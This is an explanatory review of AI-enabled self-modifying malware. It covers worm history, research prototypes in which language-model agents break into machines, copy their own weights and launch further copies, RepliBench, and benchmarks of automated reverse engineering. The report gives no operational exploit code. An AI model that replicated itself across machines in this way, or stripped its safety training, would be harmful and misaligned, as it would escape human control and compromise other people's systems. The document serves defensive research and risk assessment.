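# Self-modifying malware and automated reverse engineering: the capabilities it would need and how far they have come

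## What self-modifying malware is and what it needs in order to spread

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add that someone inserts it covertly to destroy data, run unwanted programs or otherwise compromise the victim's system. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Self-modifying malware changes its own code, and the changes may affect only how the code looks or also what it does. Both ideas are decades old, but language models have only recently become able to write and correct programs, and researchers disagree about how much more capable this makes a worm.

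A worm needs a vulnerability to get onto a machine. A vulnerability is a flaw or misconfiguration, such as a programming error in a mail server or an easily guessed password, that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Software makers fix vulnerabilities by issuing patches. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so there is no patch to install. A known vulnerability has been publicly disclosed, and it can stay open for months or years on machines whose owners never install the patch.

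Most commercial programs reach users as binaries, the compiled form that processors run and people can hardly read. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary, without the source code. Much of this work is decompilation, which translates the binary back into readable, source-like code. Attackers reverse engineer other people's software to look for flaws, and defenders reverse engineer captured malware to learn what it does. Defenders use what they learn for signature detection, which recognises malware by patterns in its code. Behavioural detection relies instead on what the malware does on a machine or network.

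An AI agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop, issuing a command and using the output to produce the next one. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

### The Morris worm and WannaCry

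Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, traced the word "worm" to the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed the name for experimental programs that travelled between machines and did useful work there. Spafford defined a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and needs that program to run. The distinction is not sharp. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) acknowledged this in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* when they stretched their own definition of a worm to include borderline cases.

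The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert Morris, was the first worm to cause wide disruption on the internet. It appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the network had about 60,000 computers. The first reports came in at 9 p.m., and by early morning it had infected thousands of machines. The audit office of the US Congress found that it got into computers in four ways (GAO, 1989). It exploited flaws in two programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and took advantage of "trusted host" settings, which let users of one machine on a local network log in to others without a password.

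Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The press figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an estimate that a tenth of the machines at MIT were infected, which somebody then extended to the whole internet. GAO noted that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines, and cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

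The program carried its four methods from the start and did not need to understand anything to use them. It ran only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with variants of Berkeley Unix, because its author had compiled it only for those. It also infected the same machines repeatedly until some could no longer do any work, which was the symptom administrators noticed most.

By Thursday morning, people at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the Morris worm and begun to analyse them. According to Spafford, the Berkeley group published interim measures less than twelve hours after the first sighting. It posted patches for the software flaws that night, and by Friday evening most sites were clean. The patches did not address weak passwords or trusted hosts. Fixing those required each site to give up some convenience, and some did not want to.

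WannaCry had even fewer ways to get into a machine. It combined ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, with a worm that spread it from machine to machine. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the outbreak of 12 May 2017 affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

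WannaCry spread through one flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, just over eight weeks before the outbreak, according to CISA's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cyber-security agency. MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017) confirmed that machines with the patch were not vulnerable to the exploit. Whoever wrote WannaCry did not need to devise that exploit, because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had made it public in April.

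The patch could have stopped WannaCry, but much of the NHS had not installed it. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the update. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed.

A quirk of the program halted the WannaCry outbreak that day. On arriving at a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a fixed web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it that evening. Because every copy carried the same check, this one registration stopped all copies that could reach the address from locking machines.

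Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, conclude from this history that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of vulnerabilities, and that patching them has been enough to interrupt its spread. The Morris worm only partly fits this rule, since no patch could close half of its ways in. But the list was still finite and contained in the program, so anyone who took a copy apart could learn everything that needed closing.

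### Three meanings of "self-modifying"

Neither of these worms depended on rewriting itself. When people say that newer malware might, they can mean quite different things.

In the oldest sense of the term, self-modifying malware changes only its appearance. It rearranges or re-encodes its code each time it copies itself, so that no two copies look alike but all of them do the same thing. Security researchers call such code polymorphic. Fred Cohen allowed for this in the 1980s in the first formal definition of a computer virus, which described a program infecting others with "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The purpose is to defeat signature detection. In May 2017, for example, CISA published patterns for recognising WannaCry, and a copy without those patterns would not have matched. Defenders can also watch how a program behaves, and how much a new appearance helps against that is a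 separate question.

Malware might also change what it does to suit the machine it encounters, either by selecting from methods built in beforehand or by inventing new ones. The Morris worm tried several methods of entry and several compiled versions of itself, all supplied by its author, and used whichever worked. The program that Guan and colleagues built around an agent examines each target and then produces an attack for it, which they call generated logic as opposed to encoded logic. Such a program need not modify itself, because it can write a single-use script and leave its own code unchanged.

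Malware would also get further if it could diagnose its own failures and correct its code. Code that works on its author's machine can fail elsewhere for ordinary reasons, such as a missing component or a command that behaves differently in another version of the operating system. If the code can't change itself, it can only recover from problems its author foresaw. Weaver and colleagues observed that a worm with a bug in its propagation code usually fails to spread at all. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the agent changed its own code after failed attempts on several occasions. The researchers had not instructed it to improve its code, and they do not regard the ability as essential to their design.

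Evidence that malware has one of these abilities is poor evidence that it has another. Malware whose code looks different every day may still fail on a machine its author never considered, and malware that works out a new attack for every target may have code so constant that a scanner detects it immediately. People who make claims about "self-modifying AI malware" often don't specify which ability they mean, though each calls for different defences. Changes to the code's appearance are a problem for scanners, attacks tailored to each target threaten anyone relying on a single patch, and self-repair mainly increases the number of machines on which a copy will start.

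### What any self-spreading program has to do

Weaver and colleagues sorted worms by how they discover targets, how they travel, how they start running on arrival, what payload they carry and who would want to use them. The payload is the part of the program that serves its author's purpose beyond spreading. A worm does not need one. In 2003, worms most commonly had no payload or one that did not work, and the Morris worm did its harm through the load it created. Guan and colleagues divide spreading into discovery, exploitation and replication. To last, a program must also keep running, survive attempts to remove it and cope with changing conditions.

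| Function | What fixed code has managed | What adaptation might add |
|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Enough to reach nearly all exposed machines | Little on the open internet, more inside an unfamiliar network |
| Gain access | Only the ways in that its author supplied | A great deal: ways in that its author did not foresee |
| Copy itself | Enough on the types of machine its author prepared for | Installation on other types |
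| Keep running | Enough, at little cost | Little, and an AI-driven program needs far more computing power |
| Survive removal | Reinfection, while the way in stays open | Perhaps much, though on thin evidence |
| Adapt to change | Selection among built-in options | New responses |

Finding targets has not been the main limit on malware's spread for a long time. Code Red, a 2001 worm, compromised about 360,000 of an estimated ten million machines running the Microsoft web server software it targeted. Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that these may have been essentially all the vulnerable servers reachable from the public internet, and the worm infected them in roughly twelve hours.

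Access differs from the other requirements because the exploit is the part of a worm that becomes outdated. Weaver and colleagues report that somebody made the Slapper worm by putting a new exploit into the source code of an older worm called Scalper. A person had to adapt the code between one worm and the next, which gave defenders time to respond. If a program could adapt its own exploit at each machine, closing one way in would no longer be enough to stop it. Reverse engineering has no row of its own in the table because it is only one means of gaining access. It can find flaws that nobody has published, but a worm may spread well enough without them. WannaCry, for example, spread through a single flaw that Microsoft had already disclosed and patched.

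Copying is usually easy for a worm if it is small and the destination is a type of machine it was built for. The Morris worm could run on only two families of machine. An AI-driven worm has to bring supporting software with it, so more can go wrong during installation, and the ability to repair a failed installation is more useful to it than it would have been to older worms.

Adaptation has so far mostly made it harder for malware to keep running. Fixed code needed few resources to do so. WannaCry set itself to start automatically with the machine, and a program of that size uses little computing power. A language model needs much more. Guan and colleagues built a worm with a model small enough for a single graphics processor, but the processor was of a class found mainly in data centres, research clusters and well-equipped companies. The worm used such processors in machines it had taken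 over. On the web page that accompanies the paper, they add that each target takes hundreds of calls to the model, which makes the worm slower than traditional ones.

Malware can survive removal by having enough copies to reinfect cleaned machines, or by staying hidden. While the Morris worm was spreading, a cleaned machine could catch it again from its neighbours unless the security holes the worm used were closed. Souppaya and Scarfone described a shift, already visible in 2013, from malware that spread quickly and conspicuously to malware designed to spread slowly and quietly while gathering information over long periods. People built this quieter malware with ordinary code. It is not known whether a program that rewrites itself would last longer. The closest experiment, by Guan and colleagues, deliberately left out concealment and any feature meant to make removal harder, so it does not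 settle this.

WannaCry's check of a fixed web address shows that fixed code cannot adapt to change. A person could have removed the check with a small edit, but the copies already released could not, so they kept running it even after it began to shut them down.

### Why general intelligence might not be necessary

One testable hypothesis is that self-modifying malware could spread and sustain itself without general intelligence, which here means competence across most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Several functions on the checklist are bounded tasks with an obvious sign of success, such as a working login or a running copy. A system could be good at these tasks and useless at nearly everything else. Enough narrow skills, joined in the right order, might therefore yield a program that spreads without any part of it understanding what the whole is doing. The Morris worm and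 WannaCry are already examples, though their skills were fixed at release.

If each copy of a worm tries *n* machines before somebody removes it, gains access to a fraction *a* of them, and starts a working copy on a fraction *c* of those, it leaves *n* × *a* × *c* successors on average. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. With invented figures of 40 machines, access to one in ten and successful copying on half of those, each copy leaves two successors, so the population grows even though each copy fails on 38 of the 40 machines. A worm can therefore spread without being as reliable as a human expert. Guan and colleagues found something similar in their experiment, where single attempts were fragile but repeated attempts by many copies made up for it.

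This calculation ignores, among other things, that copies compete for the same machines and that the supply of machines runs down. Because the factors are multiplied, one close to zero keeps the result small. A program that hardly ever gains access on a well-kept network will spread little, however well it copies itself. Defenders can also shrink *n* by removing copies sooner or by dividing the network so that each copy can reach fewer machines. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the firm TrustNet, says that spreading through real company networks is harder than in a laboratory because they are messy, with inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools in the way. His argument concerns the values of *a* and *n*, so measurement could settle it.

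Another doubt is whether narrow competence is enough to coordinate these functions. Somebody or something has to decide which function comes next, when to give up on a machine and whether to lie low after a defender reacts. In the two historical worms, the author made these decisions in advance. In the Toronto program, the researchers' own engineering supplied much of the order, because small models lose track of long tasks. Decisions about how to handle a defender who is watching and responding give no quick sign of whether they worked. If narrow competence falls short anywhere, it may well be in these decisions, and a test on a laboratory network with no active defender cannot show whether it does.

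## Four views of how close such malware is

Security researchers have drawn different conclusions from much the same laboratory results. Some hold that self-spreading AI malware is already possible. Others think AI adds little to what criminals could already do. A more cautious view is that breaking into other people's machines is becoming easy but staying on them is still hard. Still others expect defenders to gain at least as much from the new tools as attackers do. Several of the people quoted below hold parts of more than one view.

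### The capability is already here

Guan and colleagues, who built their worm at the University of Toronto, call it "a present capability". Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous uses of AI, came to the same conclusion by a different method. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had a language model break into a machine, copy its own parameters and supporting software there, and start a working copy that attacked the next machine. They conclude that "autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical."

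The Toronto argument is largely economic. A skilled team can tailor an attack to one company, but the labour is expensive, so such teams concentrate on valuable targets. A traditional worm costs almost nothing to spread but can exploit only a fixed list of flaws. A worm that used stolen computing power to work out a new attack for each machine would be both cheap and tailored. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, said in an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement was never worth a human attacker's time, but is useful to an automated attacker as a base for reaching better targets.

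Such a worm would not need exceptional skill either. Most attacks rely on published vulnerabilities, missing patches and careless configuration, although public debate about AI and hacking has concentrated on zero-days. The Toronto team argues that a worm able to read new security advisories could attack before most organisations have installed the patch. Mike Wilkes, head of security at the firm Aikido Security, told TechTarget that if a defender has had this idea, attackers have presumably started working on it too.

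Earlier evaluations rated small open-weight models as too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues argue that those evaluations gave the models too little supporting software. They think a small model reasons well enough and mainly lacks specialist knowledge, which the software around it can supply. They found that most failed break-ins came from faulty code rather than a bad plan, and they expect better models to make fewer such mistakes.

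Air and colleagues put more weight on the trend. They ran the same test on successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, and the share of attempts that ended with a working copy on the target rose from 6 to 81 per cent in under a year. They think open-weight models are close behind, and an attacker who has such a model can remove its safety training. Each copy in their experiment took an hour or less to make, while the typical company needs ten days to notice an intruder, according to a figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant.

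Neither group claims that anyone has released malware of this kind. Both tested on deliberately vulnerable machines without defences, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are easy to enter and powerful enough to run the model. Papernot adds that a person still has to launch the program. The Toronto team thinks these limits reflect the immaturity of a first prototype and do not change the threat.

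### Little has changed

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel who registered the web address that halted WannaCry, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an article on his site MalwareTech, that fast attacks without a human operator are decades old. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by the time an international operation took it down in January 2021, needed no software flaw to spread. It sent infected messages from its victims' email accounts, and later versions replied to real conversations. Hutchins adds that WannaCry still circulates, because registering the address stopped the encryption but not the spreading.

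Language models are slow by comparison. In the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello", Hutchins writes, WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems.

In *AI malware* (Finch, 2026), an interview published by Expel, Hutchins is most impatient with the claim that AI will produce malware that rewrites itself to get past every defence. He says that criminals can already buy programs that rewrite their own code without AI, that these work well, and that they are the reason the security industry moved from signature detection to behavioural detection. He argues that if a program still does the same things, it makes very little difference whether it has rewritten itself once or a billion times.

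Hutchins also tried writing malware with AI himself. When he posed as a beginner, most of the code did not work. When he used the knowledge of an average programmer, the code worked but relied on very common techniques, because models tend to reproduce what is most common in their training data. Antivirus products catch those techniques best. When he used his full expertise, he could do his usual work slightly faster. He says this hardly matters to the victim, because attackers write their malware before they break in, whether that takes three months or three hours. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), an article based on the same conversation, describes the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can produce mediocre malware but the best attackers have gained little.

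Criminals also have little reason to switch. They can already rent malware, tools that disguise it, and access to corporate networks, and Hutchins considers these services cheaper and better than anything a gang could maintain with AI. He thinks ordinary scripts could automate most of what ransomware gangs do by hand once they are inside a network, but the gangs haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. He agrees that attacks are getting faster. The security firm CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. But that time was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and he sees little evidence that AI is causing the decline.

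Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers identified what they called the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in an attack. They described two programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, that use language models to change their behaviour while running. Hutchins complains about such news in general, because any attack involving AI makes headlines while the far more numerous ordinary attacks do not. His example is PromptLock, which the press announced as the first AI-powered ransomware but which was a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. He promises to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks arrive.

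Trevor Horwitz doubts that laboratory worms would do as well on messy company networks, and he sees AI worms as an extension of problems that security chiefs already know. He told TechTarget that, in the near term, attackers are more likely to use AI for single steps such as reconnaissance, phishing or choosing an exploit. The specialists interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also less worried about AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals automating known techniques.

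### Entry is becoming easy but endurance is not

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, treats self-replication as a serious risk but not as an established ability. It has warned that a program able to replicate on its own could be anything from a nuisance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to a source of costly cyberattacks, and that the damage may be hard to reverse, so it wants to detect the ability early. So far it has found that the component skills are improving in controlled, simplified settings.

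AISI's researchers built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure those skills. It divides replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters out of storage, setting the model up on new computers, and persisting there. Air and colleagues point out that RepliBench scores these tasks separately, so a model can do well on many of them without ever completing the whole sequence. They also cite AISI's December 2025 trends report, in which measured capability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years and no model had tried to replicate unprompted.

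The consequences of failure also differ between breaking in and staying in. Another copy can retry a failed break-in, but if somebody notices a copy, defenders get a sample to study, which may help them remove the rest.

Palisade's results partly fit this picture. One older Claude model took full control of the target in every run but left a working copy in only 6 per cent of them. The gap between those two rates was much smaller for the newest version tested, but a working copy still falls well short of a lasting one. Air and colleagues ended their longest chain after three successful copies, so they did not learn how long it would have survived.

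Anthropic found a similar gap in research it published on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a small model could get itself running on most of the kinds of hardware tested, but only a very large model, hosted elsewhere, could direct the copying from machine to machine. No model that fit on cheap household devices could do the whole job.

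ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be only months away from spreading like a worm. Its researchers expect such a worm to take days to make each copy but to be hard to stamp out, because it would have no central switch. They call their estimate of its speed and reach rough because they based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the results unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them.

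### Defenders gain as much from the same tools

Google answers warnings about AI-driven attacks by pointing to two of its systems. Big Sleep searches software for unreported vulnerabilities, and CodeMender writes patches for vulnerable code. When a software maker finds a flaw first and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Defenders also have a head start because they know their own networks, often have the source code, and can search for weaknesses long before anyone attacks. An AI agent that can find a way into a network for an attacker should also be able to find it for the network's owner.

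The Toronto team accepts much of this. It proposes adapting its prototype to find and patch weaknesses, and recommends that organisations use AI to test their systems before attackers do. It adds that finding flaws is of limited use if an organisation cannot check and install the fixes quickly.

Defenders also have captured malware to study, and Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, says AI is a real help with this. He told Finch that he gives a model a binary to analyse and then checks the leads it produces. One heavily disguised script took him less than 30 seconds to unscramble. Model output sometimes includes made-up findings or overstates their certainty, so he does not rely on it alone. He is also optimistic that the search for vulnerabilities by Microsoft and others will favour defenders, provided organisations install the updates. Anthropic has announced a programme to bring its models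 and engineers to the companies that protect power grids and water systems.

Hutchins, who is relaxed about AI malware, is also sceptical about AI defence. An attacker's program usually gets a clear answer, because a step has either worked or failed. A defender's program has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and how to remove them, without shutting down the business over a false alarm. He therefore recommends older measures, such as automatically cutting off a machine when someone tries to steal passwords from it. His objection mainly concerns AI that responds to intruders already inside a network. It applies much less to systems like Google's, which look for flaws and repair them before an attack.

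### The five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could settle.

1. Does such malware need reverse engineering? If published flaws and weak passwords are enough, as the Toronto team believes, a worm can do without it. If good patching closes those ways in, the worm would need to find new flaws, often in programs available only as binaries.

2. How reliable are the exploits that AI generates? Guan and colleagues expect the errors to become rarer as models improve. Hutchins thinks language models will level off before they can replace a human operator.

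3. Does rewriting its own code help malware survive? Hutchins says it doesn't, since behavioural detection ignores how code looks. The Toronto team warns that a future worm might also change how it behaves, which its prototype made no attempt to do.

4. Can the program supply its own computing power? Toronto and Palisade used processors found mainly in data centres. Anthropic's results leave open whether cheap devices could ever be enough.

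5. Do laboratory results carry over to defended networks? Horwitz expects real networks to be much harder, and Hutchins notes that even an advanced Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, usually failed to take over AISI's undefended test network. Guan and colleagues agree that they did not test against active defenders, but maintain that their central finding does not depend on it.

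## How far automated reverse engineering has come, and whether a worm needs it

A worm that could find new flaws in any program it encountered would not depend on published flaws. If a program were available only as a binary, the worm would have to reverse engineer it, and compilers discard much of the information that would help.

### What compilation discards and how analysis recovers it

A compiler keeps what the processor needs and drops most of the rest. According to *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026), the losses include variable names, comments, the arrangement of the code into loops and conditions, and some information about types (whether a value is a number, a piece of text or an address in memory). One of the paper's examples is a short function called `hash_find`, which looks up an item in a table. After compilation and decompilation, the function is called `func5`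 and its two inputs are called `a1` and `a2`. A programmer can tell at a glance what the original does, but not what the decompiled version does.

A harmless function shows how analysts work backwards. This one counts how many exam marks in a list are 50 or higher:

```
int count_passes(int marks[], int n) {
    int passes = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (marks[i] >= 50) passes++;
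    return passes;
}
```

In the binary, the function is a short run of bytes. Disassembly translates these into the processor's instructions, such as "fetch four bytes from memory" or "compare this value with 49". Compilers often replace "at least 50" with "more than 49", which means the same for whole numbers. Disassembly can go wrong because binaries mix instructions with data, and on most PCs the instructions vary in length. A disassembler that starts at the wrong byte can produce instructions that look plausible but are wrong.

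The next stage is to map the control flow, the order in which instructions can run. In the example, one jump leads back to an earlier instruction, which forms a loop. Another jump skips the counting step when a value is 49 or less, so the loop contains a condition.

A decompiler has to infer types from how the code uses each value. The function reads four bytes, moves forward by four and reads again, so its first input is probably the address of a list of 32-bit numbers. The second input determines when the loop stops, so it is probably the length of the list. These inferences can be wrong. Dramko and colleagues note that a compiler may keep a 32-bit number in a 64-bit slot, which leads the decompiler to report the wrong type. A decompiler may also report that a function returns a result when the function has only left an unused value where results normally go.

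The decompiler can now write readable code, something like this:

```
int func1(int *a1, int a2) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a2) {
        if (a1[v2] > 49) v1 = v1 + 1;
        v2 = v2 + 1;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

This function behaves exactly like the original, but it doesn't show what it is for. Nothing in it refers to exams, and it could just as well count days on which the temperature reached 50 degrees. Evidence of its purpose has to come from elsewhere in the program, perhaps from an on-screen message that reads "Number of passes". If a language model renames the function `count_passes`, the name is a guess, though perhaps a very good one.

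Language models mostly help with these last stages. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), AI agents work on decompiled code, which most often comes from Ghidra or IDA Pro, both conventional programs.

### What no procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a mathematical limit on automated reverse engineering. If some programs have a particular property that depends only on what they compute, and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

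The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program counts exam passes correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then counts passes. The new program would count passes correctly only if P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

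Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to computer viruses in the 1980s. If a perfect virus detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is called harmless and never spreads if it is called a virus.

These results rule out a method that works on every program, but any particular program may still be easy to understand. They also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. The limit applies equally to attackers, defenders, people and machines.

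In practice, analysts accept a method that sometimes gives no answer. The program that Dramko and colleagues built, also called Faultless, compares two functions and declares them equivalent only when it can prove it. They tested it on pairs of original and decompiled functions, nearly all of which were equivalent. It proved 51 per cent of the pairs equivalent when the compiler had not optimised the code (rewritten it to run faster), and 43 to 45 per cent when it had. It usually took less than a second. In a separate trial on 881 functions, it wrongly declared two functions equivalent only five times. The researchers examined 30 of its failures by hand. Nine came from inherent limits of the method, while more than half came from ordinary bugs, unsupported features and faulty test data. On functions of this size, the tool failed more often because of unfinished engineering than because of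 undecidability.

### Code that looks right and code that behaves the same

Researchers first scored neural-network decompilers by how closely the text of their output resembled the original source. This is a poor measure because one wrong symbol can change what a function does while leaving the text almost identical. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) traces the move towards running the code instead. LLM4Decompile, a family of specialised models from 2024, was tested on whether its code compiled and gave correct outputs. In 2025 the DecompileBench benchmark extended testing to 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. More recent studies often use general-purpose models.

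Running the code is a better test, but it only covers the inputs that were tried. If a model recovered the exam function with "more than 50" in place of "more than 49", the function would pass every test that didn't include a score of 50.

*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) describes a subtler case. A function checks whether a requested stretch of data fits inside a fixed area of memory. The recovered version adds the starting position to the length and compares the sum with the size of the area. A 32-bit sum that grows too large starts again from zero, so the recovered version then accepts a request that the original would reject. The recovered version still passed all the tests supplied, including some at the boundary.

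Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens by compiling 120 functions for two types of processor at four levels of optimisation, which gave 960 tasks. Ghidra's raw output, their baseline, passed all ten tests in only about 13 per cent of tasks, mainly because the rest would not compile. They then had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash repair the code using compiler errors, failed tests and any inputs on which the two versions behaved differently. The repaired code passed all ten tests in 97.2 per cent of tasks.

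In far fewer tasks, 56.5 per cent, the code passed the tests and a completed systematic comparison with the original binary found no difference. Most of the shortfall comes from comparisons that timed out or stayed incomplete, so it does not mean that the code was wrong. The researchers also checked the first version in each run to pass all ten tests, and confirmed a difference in behaviour in 4.5 per cent of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because so many comparisons did not finish.

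Dramko and colleagues used Faultless to grade GPT-5.5 on functions from real software, typically about 14 lines long. They proved the model's version equivalent to the original source for 56.5 per cent of unoptimised functions and 46.2 per cent of optimised ones. These figures understate the model's ability, since most of the rejected versions they examined were correct. Its actual errors included leaving out a function call.

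They also sent GPT-5.5 the problems Faultless reported and let it try up to three more times. Agreement with the conventional decompiler's output rose to about 92 per cent, which may be enough for someone who wants to trust the model's output, but agreement with the original source barely changed. GPT-5.5 had often responded by copying the decompiler's version more closely.

### Agents that analyse whole programs

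A whole program is harder to reverse engineer than a single function because the analyst has to decide where to look. Researchers often test this with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find text hidden in a binary. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 such puzzles. With standard instructions, the models solved between 45 and 62 per cent of them.

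The researchers also divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer, and recorded how far each run got. On hard puzzles, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but then failed to understand it. For example, they failed to recognise the algorithm or to state what a valid input would look like. Giving the agents more money or time, or urging them to persist, turned only 10 to 15 per cent of the failed runs into successes. Some of the successes were also suspect. For one public collection of student puzzles, models could reproduce answers from the description alone, without the binary. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones have appeared since.

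*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with human analysts. The researchers tested the models on two small programs that people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored them on the same seven points of understanding. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, they could rule out a score more than one point below that of the best human analysts on either program. The other six models, including both that were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, were much less consistent.

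The successful agents jumped around the program, fetched large amounts of code and rarely looked at anything twice, whereas human analysts kept returning to functions they had already read. The agents' approach works only while the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Doria and colleagues checked whether 4,000 real binaries would fit in a window of a million tokens (word fragments), which is large by current standards. Depending on the group of programs, between 2 and 39 per cent did not fit even after decompilation.

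Tests that use small programs and familiar puzzles may therefore overstate the models' abilities. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. From these they produced 262 binaries, many with added protection against analysis. Each binary came with six tasks, such as decoding files in an unknown format or undoing the effects of simulated malware. The experts also wrote reference solutions that earned full marks, which showed that every task was solvable.

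| Model | Binaries with a gradable result, of 262 | All six tasks solved | No task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 56.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.0% | 82.8% |

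The percentages cover only gradable results. GPT-6 Astra often refused to take part on safety grounds and had no gradable result on any game or firmware (the software built into a device). It fully solved 149 of all 262 binaries, or 57 per cent.

GPT-5.5, a close relative of a model that matched the best human analysts on small programs, solved fewer than one in 25 of these. Program size seems to explain much of the difference. Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 eight versions of a compression program of about 1,100 lines, and it solved all of them in about seven minutes each. When they used a full-sized program for the same kind of task, it solved three of eight.

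The weaker models also relied heavily on function and variable names. Removing these from the binaries lowered the four weakest models' scores by between 50 and 71 per cent, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Protection against analysis was a greater obstacle for most models. On otherwise identical builds, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although it cost about 50 per cent more to run per task solved.

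In a separate trial without safeguards or spending limits, GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks in 88.0 per cent of single attempts. Given four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 99.2 per cent of the binaries. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, at 82.1 and 98.1 per cent. For 69 of the binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers had an answer key, but someone examining an unknown program would have to decide which solution to believe without one.

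Several co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose interests the results affect. Outsiders can ask to have a model tested but can't inspect the tasks. Even so, scores vary so widely that it seems safe to accept the main finding that most current models are poor at realistic reverse engineering and the best have recently become good at it.

### Taking malware apart for defence

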